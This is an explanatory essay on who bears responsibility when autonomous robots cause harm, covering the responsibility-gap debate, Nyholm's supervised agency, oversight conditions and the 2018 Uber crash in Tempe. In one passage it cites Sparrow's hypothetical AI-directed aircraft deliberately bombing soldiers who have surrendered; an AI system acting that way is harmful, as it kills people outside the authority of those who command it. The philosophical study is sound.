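# Responsibility for autonomous robots: who oversees them, who controls them and whose preferences they follow

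## Robots, the people around them, and the meanings of responsibility

Moral philosophers, engineers and lawyers all study who should answer when an autonomous robot, a machine that senses its surroundings and moves without step-by-step human commands, injures someone or damages something. The current debate dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn in use would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He called this a "responsibility gap", and philosophers have since disputed whether it exists, mostly in discussing weapons and self-driving cars.

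An invented but ordinary case shows how many people may be involved with one robot. A hospital delivery robot carrying medicines from the pharmacy comes out of a lift and knocks down a visitor, who breaks her wrist. The robot's maker designed it and still sends it software updates. The hospital owns it. A nurse on the fourth floor sent it to make the delivery. A remote worker suggests a way round when the robot gets stuck and can halt it with a button. A site supervisor monitors the whole fleet from a basement office and can take any robot out of service. A porter who had no part in the delivery was standing by the lift, within reach of the robot's red stop button.

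What each of them owes the visitor depends partly on two words, "autonomous" and "responsible", that different professions use differently.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Engineers call a robot autonomous even when someone else chooses its tasks. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks on the basis of sensing and current state, without human intervention. The hospital robot counts as autonomous because nobody steers it from pharmacy to ward. It would still count if it sometimes waited for the remote worker's advice, since autonomy comes in degrees. ISO classifies an arm that a distant worker moves directly as only a "robotic device".

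Independence alone is a poor measure of what a machine can do. Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, points out that a landmine is fully autonomous on common definitions, because it detects a footstep and explodes without help. But it lacks "autonomous power", his term for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can manage on its own. A delivery robot has more of this power than a landmine, which has one trigger and one action, because the robot has to track moving people, plan a route and revise it on the way.

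In moral philosophy, autonomy means self-government. For Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a fully autonomous agent acts for ends that are its own and that it has in some sense chosen, which is why nobody else is responsible for what it does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, warn against confusing this with a machine's capacity to work unsupervised. The hospital robot can work unsupervised, but it does not govern itself. The argument that an owner is not to blame because the robot acted autonomously works only if the robot governs itself, and the facts usually show only that it can work unsupervised.

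A collaborative robot, or cobot, usually means an arm or other machine that can work alongside people, as the trade publication Manufacturing Dive explains. ISO's revised safety standard for industrial robots avoids the term, according to Packaging News' *What's in a name?*, and uses "collaborative" only for the application, meaning a particular use of a robot. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous once a factory fits it with a welding torch, so the firm that sets up the application shares responsibility for its safety with the maker. The hospital robot falls outside that standard, because ISO excludes healthcare robots and service robots that the public can reach.

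### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose an inquiry into the fall finds that the nurse's order set the robot going, so she is among the causes of the accident. Causal responsibility of this kind does not by itself imply blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a careful scientist who causes her colleagues' deaths when a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles, dropping a glass tube of toxin.

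The site supervisor's job is to keep the robots' lane in the corridor clear. This is role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position, and she met it by checking the lane at seven, when it was empty. At half past seven the porter parked an empty bed across the lane to save himself a walk, although he knew that the robots swing into the public half of the corridor to get round obstacles. He is morally responsible, which means that it is fitting to blame him. The hospital's director knew none of this, but the visitor can reasonably ask her why machines drive through that corridor at all, and she owes a reply. This is answerability, the duty to explain one's reasons. If local law makes the owner of a machine compensate the people it injures, the hospital pays for the visitor's treatment. This kind of liability can fall on an organisation even when nobody in it did wrong.

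These senses of responsibility are connected in some ways. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats some causal part in the outcome as necessary for moral responsibility, but defines this broadly enough to include giving an order. Neglecting a role also brings blame, so if the supervisor had skipped her round, she would share the blame with the porter. Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and liability together for most of his paper. This is convenient but risky, because an insurer can pay when nobody is to blame, so a gap in moral responsibility need not leave a victim without compensation.

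The porter and the nurse differ in control and knowledge, the two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral responsibility. Hellström traces them to Aristotle, who held that a voluntary action must originate in the agent and that the agent must be aware of what he is doing. Matthias gives a modern version in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which requires that the person know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives. Ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light because she never learned the rule is still to blame, since drivers ought to know it.

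### The argument for a gap

In a version of the story without the porter, the lane was clear and everybody did their job. The robot hit the visitor because its software, which adjusts routes from experience, had found that cutting the corner by the lift saved time. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a learning robot dog finds that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

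His argument starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The maker hands control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Sometimes nobody is at fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a rover through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover drops into a hole, society accepts the loss as an accident.

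Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its path. If it falls into a hole, the operator can reply that he never commanded it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and correctly coded, and that the rover gathered the decisive data on Mars, after launch. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, makes the problem worse, because a system that learns this way during operation has to make mistakes as it works.

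Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, carried the argument into war. In his example an aircraft under the direction of artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, with no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. He asks whom a court should try. Put together, the two papers give an argument with these steps:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could know what was likely to happen.
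2. The maker of a learning robot can neither predict nor control what it does after delivery.
3. The person who sends it out, such as a commanding officer, does not determine what it does.
4. The robot itself cannot be morally responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So for some of the harms that robots cause, nobody is morally responsible.

Sparrow adds that a company passes the risk to buyers if it warns them that the system may attack the wrong target. In his view, blaming programmers for what an autonomous system later does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This argument is most convincing for robots that keep learning after delivery. A maker that trains the software beforehand and releases it in fixed versions can at least test each version, even if it cannot read the trained software line by line.

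Sparrow acknowledges that the officer is harder to excuse. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place, because whoever orders the shot accepts the risk. Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so orders influence its behaviour but do not fully determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer. The distinction between the two kinds of autonomy matters here. Sparrow concedes that "fire and forget" weapons, which merely find their own way to a target, raise no new difficulty, and he leaves the sense in which a smarter weapon "could" do otherwise "somewhat mysterious". A hospital robot has no ends of its own, so the case for a responsibility gap has to rest on unpredictability alone.

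Sparrow argues that docking the machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would make people feel they owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. No existing weapon is close to meeting this condition. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to bear the blame themselves.

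Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and instead calls for changes in moral practice and legislation.

A responsibility gap in this sense means that nobody is responsible. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible but it is hard to work out how much responsibility each bears. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates that problem with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An open door, an unstable ship and several people's omissions all contributed to the disaster.

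### Where the replies part company

Some philosophers, Heather Roff among them, accept the argument. Those who reject it deny different steps:

- **Control over the harmful event is necessary.** *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies this: whoever knowingly starts a risky course of events answers for the result.
- **Responsibility depends on capacities such as control in the first place.** Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh ground it in human practices of holding one another responsible, on the reading of Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*.
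- **Nobody can take on responsibility without control.** Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of high standing accepts it voluntarily.
- **The maker cannot keep control.** Technical optimists hold that engineers can trace a harm to an agent or design the risk down to a tolerable level.
- **The sender lacks the relevant control.** Johannes Himmelreich replies that a commander controls the risk of harm, even without controlling the harm.
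- **The robot cannot be responsible.** Christian List and others think that some machines could, to a degree, be held to account.
- **No other candidate remains.** Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the whole military chain of command, and Sven Nyholm to human-robot collaborations under human supervision.

A further group, which Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call trivialisers, doubts that a gap would be a serious problem even if it occurred.

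The main example in the reply about risk is a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the wheel at the moment of impact, yet few people would excuse him, because he knew the danger and chose to drive. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that knowing about a risk cannot be enough to make someone responsible, since a tourist who knows that muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. The objection is sound against a careless statement of the view. But the driver puts other people at risk, while the tourist risks only his own safety and is then wronged by a thief. A hospital that puts a heavy machine in a public corridor is more like the driver.

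Matthias and his critics disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for harm a robot causes. Matthias says that knowing a machine's average performance does not settle who is responsible for a particular error, though he allows that a maker might be to blame for selling a dangerous product without adequate warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. Users cannot know when or where a self-driving car will hit a cyclist, but they know that such accidents happen. The paper still leaves room for a responsibility gap where the kind of harm was unforeseeable. The critics' view seems more convincing for familiar dangers such as collisions. It narrows the gap without closing it, and it may leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which the public wants to punish someone but no one is a proper target.

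Oimann and Tollon complain that the debate has focused on weapons and cars in general terms, with little attention to what a given system can do and where people use it. The people around the machine matter just as much. In his example of automated cancer diagnosis, Matthias rules out constant expert supervision because the machine is meant for places where no expert is available, whereas in the hospital people are watching the machine.

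The people and organisations around a robot can have three roles. A supervisor monitors the robot's behaviour and has the authority to correct or stop it. An operator is whoever can start, steer, take over or stop the robot at a given moment. A principal is a party whose goals or preferences the robot's behaviour serves by design. ISO combines parts of the first two roles, defining the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), adds the power to change parameters and programs. In the hospital, the site supervisor watches the robot, the nurse starts it, and the remote worker can halt it. The porter could also have halted it during the second or two when the red button was within his reach. The robot's haste served the hospital's delivery targets and a patient waiting upstairs for the medicine.

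## Supervised agency and the five questions for finding who is responsible

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2017) replies to the gap argument by denying that self-driving cars and military robots act on their own, though he accepts that they are fairly sophisticated agents. They work with people who start, supervise and manage them, and it makes sense to hold some of those people responsible. Nyholm complains that other philosophers assume, without much argument, that the machines are independent and then go straight to accidents. He begins by asking what kind of agency robots have when they work as intended.

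### The Google and Tesla crashes of 2016

He models his main examples on two crashes. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars ran into a bus in Mountain View, California, damaging the car but injuring nobody. Blame for earlier collisions had always gone to human drivers. This time Google wrote in its accident report, "We clearly bear some responsibility", and promised to update the software so that its cars would better predict how buses and other large vehicles behave.

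In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". It too promised to improve its product, by helping the sensors detect moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm takes this promise as a partial admission that the product helped to cause the death, even though Tesla denied legal and perhaps also moral responsibility for it.

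A company's statement about its own crash is weak evidence of who was responsible. Google's and Tesla's statements are useful because the companies assumed different supervisors. Google's engineers supervised their own test car, whereas Tesla left supervision to the customer.

### Four levels of agency

Nyholm classifies agents by the functions they can perform, and each level requires more than the one before. An agent has basic agency if it pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and drops them into a bucket. Principled agency adds rules that limit how the agent may pursue its goal, as the rules of a sport limit how players may score. Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority, like a referee, who watches the agent and can stop it or take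 over control.

A responsible agent must be able to understand criticism and respond to it, either by defending its actions or by changing them. It can defend them by appealing to principles that it thinks its critics could accept too. People who argue this way treat each other as equals who owe one another reasons, while a supervisor can simply give an order.

A self-driving car has the first three kinds of agency within the limited domain of traffic. It pursues a destination using its sensors and an internal model of the road, and its programming makes it obey traffic rules. It is supervised because somebody can always overrule it, whether the person in the car, who can take over some or all of the driving, or the engineers who monitor its performance and update it. But the car lacks responsible agency because it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions or take responsibility for them.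 Nyholm compares it to a small child, who can fetch a toy and follow her parents' rules but cannot yet argue about the merits of those rules.

Nyholm counts as supervisors both a driver who is ready to brake to prevent a collision and an engineer who sends out an update a month after one, although the update can prevent only later collisions. This broad idea of supervision makes it easy for a robot to qualify as supervised, and it leaves open how much each supervisor could have done about a particular accident.

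### Who starts the activity

An agent can be supervised without collaborating with its supervisor. Nyholm imagines a child playing with her toys because she wants to, while her parents supervise her. He calls this individual agency, since the activity is her own. Then a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to make sure she does it the way the parent wants. The raking is collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the work, because she is pursuing a goal the parent set and the parent regulates how she does it.

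A self-driving car is like the child with the rake in that other people set its goals. The person who needs groceries decides to go to the store, and car designers and lawmakers set the car's goals for safety and for obeying traffic rules. A military robot likewise pursues the aims of its commanders. But the child can also go off and play, whereas Nyholm thinks the car is incapable of independent agency. He finds support in a 2012 report in which the US military's Defense Science Board told commanders that humans supervise all machines to some degree.

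The parent in the example is both principal and supervisor, because the parent wants the leaves raked and watches the raking. With a robot, different people can easily hold these roles.

### The five cases

Nyholm applies the idea to five cases, the first of which involves no robot:

1. **The bank robbery.** An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. Nyholm holds the adult responsible, since the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible moral agent involved.
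2. **The car supervised by its driver.** A person travels in a car in autonomous mode, supervises the driving, and would take over or give new instructions if needed. This is modelled on the Tesla crash, and Nyholm assigns responsibility to the person in the car.
3. **The car monitored by its maker.** The company that built the car watches how it performs and updates it to fit the company's own judgement of how it should drive. This is modelled on the Google crash. Nyholm regards the people who make and update the car as the main bearers of responsibility.
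4. **The military robot supervised by its commanders.** Officers set the robot's goals and will stop using it if it fails to achieve them. Nyholm holds the officers responsible, as he did the driver.
5. **The military robot updated by its designers.** The designers check whether the officers are satisfied, and change the robot to suit the officers' preferences. Officers and designers are now both candidates. Nyholm leaves open which of them bears more responsibility, but sees no reason to think that nobody does.

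The verdict on the driver assumes that he is supervising the car and would step in. Nyholm reports an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that accidents with automated cars will be too rare for users to stay alert enough to prevent them, so we can't expect them to. If they are right, many real passengers will not be supervising in this way, and Nyholm's reasoning would not support a company's claim that every customer is in control.

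The case of the car monitored by its maker is harder if the traveller has bought the car and does not work for the company. The traveller chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there, so the car helps the owner to travel and the company to serve a customer. Nyholm says it is very difficult to decide who is most responsible in this case, and he does not try to settle the question.

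### The five questions

In place of a formula, Nyholm offers five questions to ask about a car that is driving itself:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the car operating while in "autopilot" or "autonomous" mode?
2. Who is currently able to start, take over, or, at least, stop the car?
3. Whose preferences about driving style is the car conforming to in that mode?
4. Who is better situated to observe and monitor how the car actually behaves on the road?
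5. Who understands how the car functions, at least on a "macro-level"?

He asks the same questions about military robots, replacing the road with the battlefield and preferences about driving style with preferences about "functioning". The questions about supervision and monitoring identify supervisors, the question about starting and stopping identifies operators, and the question about preferences identifies principals. The last question, about knowledge, sets a modest standard, since a person can understand in general what a car will do without being able to read its software.

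Nyholm adds that ownership and roles count too, because not every responsibility depends on direct control. In the hospital case, the five questions alone would give too much weight to the porter's access to the stop button and too little to the hospital's ownership of the robot and its decision about where to run it.

Nyholm does not rank the questions or say how to weigh them. De Jong (2019) objects that problems arise when several people are involved but are not obviously collaborating.

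### The randomising device

Nyholm answers the gap argument's claims about prediction and control with an example. Suppose someone chooses to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that she can neither predict nor control it. If it hurts somebody, she is responsible. Unpredictability and lack of control are therefore not enough to excuse the user. Nyholm infers that a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine were also a strongly independent agent, and on his account today's cars and military robots are not.

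He thinks a real gap might arise if a military robot materialised out of nowhere and joined a battle, since it might be unclear whether any of the people there were responsible for what it did. He also accepts that people could one day lose control of advanced robots they are unable to stop or update, and that such cases would need a different analysis. But he thinks that possibility shouldn't decide how people assign responsibility for machines they can control.

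The example of the randomising device shows that unpredictability does not always excuse the user. However, it is convincing largely because she knows the device is dangerous. If she had good reason to believe it harmless, it would be much less clear that she was to blame. Like the other arguments from known risk, Nyholm's reply leaves room for a responsibility gap when a robot causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

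### Do people and robots act together?

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, makes the sharpest criticism of Nyholm's account, though he agrees with most of Nyholm's verdicts. He grants that robots have supervised agency, and that the adult, the supervising driver and the car company are the responsible parties in their respective cases, but he denies that the driver and the car are doing anything together.

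Two friends out for a walk are doing something together, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not. Philosophers of action usually explain the difference by a shared intention, and some of their theories exclude robots from the start. Margaret Gilbert holds that partners take on obligations towards each other, which only a being capable of having obligations can do. For John Searle, shared intentions are a basic biological phenomenon. Köhler therefore tests Nyholm's claim against Michael Bratman's less demanding theory, which he considers Nyholm's best chance. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben share an intention to drive home if and only if they meet three conditions:

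1. Anna intends that the two of them drive home, and Ben intends this too.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, in accordance with them, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if both can be carried out. If Anna plans to take the motorway and Ben the coast road, their subplans don't mesh until one of them accepts the other's route.

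Köhler allows that a self-driving car in Ben's place would have intentions, in the thin sense that some of its internal states function as intentions do in a person. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car intends only to reach a certain address. The car does everything its passenger wants from it, but neither intends that the two of them drive home. The first condition therefore fails, and so do the other two, which build on it.

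Bratman's theory is about equals, but Nyholm has in mind a hierarchy in which people give the orders. Köhler therefore turns to an extension of the theory by the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro. For Anna and Ben to act together in a hierarchy, they must share an intention, as before, and one of them, say Anna, must have authority over the other in that activity. Anna intends that Ben adopt her orders as his subplans and revise his other subplans to fit, Ben intends to do so, and both know this. Shapiro changes only how the plans come to mesh. Anna and Ben must each still intend that they act together, but a car can obey its passenger without any such intention.

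Köhler concludes that supervised agency is not sufficient for collaborative agency. He leaves open whether an engineer could build a robot that met the conditions, but expects that most robots won't need to meet them.

Köhler's criticism slightly simplifies Nyholm's view. Nyholm does not count every supervised agent as a collaborator, since the child with the toys is supervised but acts alone. For Nyholm, it also matters that someone else set the goal. The argument still fails, however, because the passenger in Köhler's example did set the goal. Nyholm could reply that by collaboration he means something looser than a shared intention, but then collaboration explains very little. The adult in the bank robbery is responsible because she planned it, supervised it and understood that it was wrong, whatever the child intended.

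### Robots as instruments

Köhler proposes that people are responsible for robots because they use them as instruments. An instrument can be an agent. People ride horses, use dogs to find drugs and keep cats to control pests, and nobody thinks that the animals' agency relieves their owners of responsibility.

The example of trained animals also shows what some of the relevant duties are. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must prepare them properly for the job, make sure handlers can control them, warn buyers of the dangers and see that users are trained too. A police officer who works with an attack dog must know the risks, protect bystanders and never order the dog to attack an innocent person. Anyone who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog hurts somebody. Köhler applies similar duties to the makers and users of robots, but thinks these should be stricter because people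 have more control over a robot than over an animal.

On this view, whether a robot is an agent makes no difference to responsibility. Köhler compares a dog with a machine whose behaviour is partly random, each with a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander. He sees no moral difference between choosing the dog and choosing the machine.

Köhler separates two kinds of unpredictability. Sometimes nobody can predict what a system will do. This is harmless in a chess program, but sending such an unpredictable armed robot into battle would be reckless, and whoever did so would be responsible for the result. More often, a system is reliable but nobody can rule out an occasional failure. People who knowingly accept that risk will often be responsible if a failure causes harm, depending on how likely and how serious the harm was and on whether the maker had done its job. If the risk was low,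 the harm was not too serious and everyone had taken due care, Köhler calls the event an accident for which nobody is responsible, and sees no responsibility gap.

Much of Nyholm's account still holds if the robot is an instrument rather than a partner. Both philosophers hold that people are responsible and the robot is not. Köhler says Nyholm's five questions are exactly those one would ask after something went wrong with an instrument. In his view, the adult in the bank robbery is also using the child as an instrument, although children have interests that matter morally and robots probably don't.

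The two accounts differ on accidents in which nobody was at fault. Suppose the hospital and the robot's maker had tested the robot thoroughly and made a collision very unlikely, but it still knocked the visitor down. Köhler could accept that nobody was to blame. Nyholm writes that there should be no real doubt that the key people involved bear responsibility, so he would presumably ask which of them bears the most. His questions identify candidates for responsibility, but Köhler's duties of care are needed to establish what each candidate ought to have done.

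Köhler's explanation is the safer of the two because it reaches the same verdicts without taking a position on whether robots share intentions with people. The comparison with animals is weaker, though, in that a dog trainer's involvement normally ends when the dog is handed over, whereas a robot's maker may keep monitoring the robot and can change how it behaves after the sale. Nyholm's example of a car monitored by its maker captures this continuing involvement better than the sale of a police dog does.

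### Later positions

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, finds a limited sense in which people and robots work jointly. When two men lift a piano onto a truck, each does his part because the other is doing his, and they share an end that neither could achieve alone. Two robots could also lift the piano, adjusting to each other's movements. Miller calls this a "joint doing" rather than a joint action, because the robots have a function that someone programmed into them and no end of their own. If a man and a robot lifted the piano together, getting it onto the truck would achieve the man's end and fulfil the robot's function.

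Robots could in this way fill simple positions in an organisation, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. Miller thinks they cannot fill a role that carries moral rights and duties, such as that of a police officer. He also distinguishes authority from causal control. A junior officer can recognise that a superior has the right to give an order, but existing robots recognise no rights or duties. If Miller is correct, Nyholm's word "deferential" fits robots only loosely, and they are even further from meeting Shapiro's conditions about authority than Köhler supposed. Miller, like Köhler, concludes that robots are instruments.

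Other writers disagree about whether "collaboration" is an acceptable word. A text published by CASSIS (2023), a research centre at the University of Bonn, objects that collaborators must have similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility, and that present AI systems are not similar to humans in this way. Strasser (2023) argues that some interactions with machines are more than tool use even though the machines are not full moral agents. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further, arguing that a human and a machine can form a genuine collective agent without shared consciousness if their goals align, their functions complement each other and their interaction is stable. These criteria are easier to meet than Bratman's, and a driver with a well-designed car might satisfy them. But a pedestrian injured by the pair would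 still need to know which person should be held responsible.

The view furthest from Köhler's comes from sociology. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that agency arises in the relations between people and machines, so it is a mistake to assign responsibility to separate actors. Their example is a wristband for a boy who washes his hands compulsively. It measures signs of stress and gently signals him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on engineers, sensor data and his parents, and none of these people controls or fully understands the whole arrangement.

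Much the same is true of a hospital delivery robot, but people with only partial control over it still have some control. Kropp and Renner themselves observe that people can deliberately change technology, which cannot change itself, and that people always authorise its introduction. These observations lead back to the individual decisions that Nyholm and Köhler start from. A wristband that prompts its wearer is also a poor model for a delivery robot, because the robot can knock over a stranger.

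Nyholm has written repeatedly about how people and robots relate. In *Can a robot be a good colleague?*, Nyholm and Smids (2020) took up that question partly because some people already treat the robots they work with as valued colleagues. Being treated this way does not make a robot answerable for its share of the work.

In *The Future of Human Responsibility*, Nyholm (2025) discusses whether AI may leave gaps in praise as well as in blame. He argues that praise and blame need separate treatment because people have different incentives to accept them and the standards for deserving them differ. A company may accept credit for a robot's successes more readily than blame for its failures. His 2017 questions do not distinguish between good and bad outcomes, so the same answers might not settle responsibility for both.

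*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong 2025), from Nyholm's research group in Munich, recommends that when nobody seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go primarily to people who had what Gong calls "prerequisite control" and expected to benefit personally. Expected benefit is an additional consideration, because Nyholm's third question is about whose preferences a robot follows, not who profits. A car may follow its passenger's preference for gentle driving while the company earns money from every trip.

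## Oversight: what a supervisor must be able to know and do

Nyholm uses the word "supervisor" so broadly that we can infer little about a supervisor's responsibility without knowing what that person could see and change while the robot was moving.

### From operating to supervising

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied what happens to people's work when they stop running a process by hand and start looking after a machine that runs it. He called the new work supervisory control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise his account as five functions, which the supervisor performs in order:

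1. Plan what the machine should do and how.
2. Instruct the machine accordingly, by programming or configuring it.
3. Monitor it as it works, to notice faults.
4. Intervene when necessary.
5. Learn from the result and do better next time.

Before visiting hours, the hospital's site supervisor decides which corridors the robots may use and enters these limits into the fleet software. During her shift, she follows the robots on a map and stops any that leave the permitted corridors. On Fridays, she reviews the week's near misses and changes the limits.

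A supervisor's work differs from both watching and hands-on control. A patient watching the robots from a bench has no say in what they do, while a worker who uses a joystick to drive a stuck robot out of a corner decides each of its movements. The supervisor leaves the movements to the robot but keeps the authority to change them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight in much this way, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Such influence includes stopping the system, reversing its decisions and adjusting its settings, but not making engineering decisions. An engineer who only sends out updates, whom Nyholm counts as a supervisor, is therefore at best a borderline case.

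### The four conditions, removed one at a time

Sterz and colleagues, a group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists, reason from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A supervisor can reliably do that only if she meets four conditions:

- She has causal power, meaning that some action open to her would avert the harm.
- She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the danger and choose the right action.
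- She has self-control, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- She has fitting intentions, which here means that she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible. An effective supervisor is then a morally responsible person who also intends to do the job. Supervisors can be more or less effective, and how effective they need to be depends on the setting.

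Suppose the site supervisor meets all four conditions on the morning of the accident. Her screen shows the robot cutting the corner and the visitor stepping out of the lift. She presses the stop button in time to prevent the fall.

The supervisor has no causal power if the wireless signal drops out near the lift and her command never reaches the robot. She sees the collision coming but can't prevent it, and it would be unfair to blame her. Sterz and colleagues call a button like this, which has no effect, a pseudo-option, as distinct from an option that is real but unattractive. If her only working button halted every robot in the building and delayed the whole afternoon's medicines, she could still press it, and if she didn't, she would have to explain why.

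She might instead lack epistemic access. The button works, but the map shows the robot only as a moving dot, so she cannot know that a visitor is in front of it. She is not responsible for failing to stop the robot, unless she switched off the camera or never bothered to learn how to use it.

Loss of self-control is harder to judge. The supervisor is in the eleventh hour of her shift and has stopped taking in the forty robots on her screen, none of which has ever needed her. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example, in which watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. By their definition, she is not responsible for missing the collision. That seems right if the hospital imposed the shift, but wrong if she was tired because she had been out drinking until four in the morning. Her fault would then lie in an earlier choice, like that of a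 driver who knows he has epilepsy and drives anyway. The definition gives the right answer only if we also apply it to the moment when she made that choice.

Finally, suppose the supervisor is alert, sees everything and has a working stop button, but lets the robot keep going because every stop lowers the delivery figures on which the hospital judges her. The oversight has failed and she is fully responsible, though the hospital also contributed by choosing those targets. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but that satisfying and motivating work may make good ones more likely.

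People who are not supervisors can also meet the three conditions for responsibility. The porter would have met them all if he had seen the collision coming and could have reached the red button. One might then blame him for standing by, but not for failing to keep watch. The site supervisor's role gives her a further duty to put herself in a position to notice.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the driving system, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency.

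*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the collision using the car's data and footage from cameras that faced the road and the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
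| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts that she will either stay put or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
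| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

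The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also had not programmed it to assume that pedestrians away from a crossing might want to cross. Yet Uber trained its drivers to look out for such people, and its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times.

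Uber deliberately made its software wait one second when a hazard called for very hard braking, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to act, but the car did not alert the driver that the wait had begun. The car would then brake up to Uber's limit if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

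The Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have served as a backup, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the result favoured Volvo's product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found in a track test with a dummy that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

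Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting out, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

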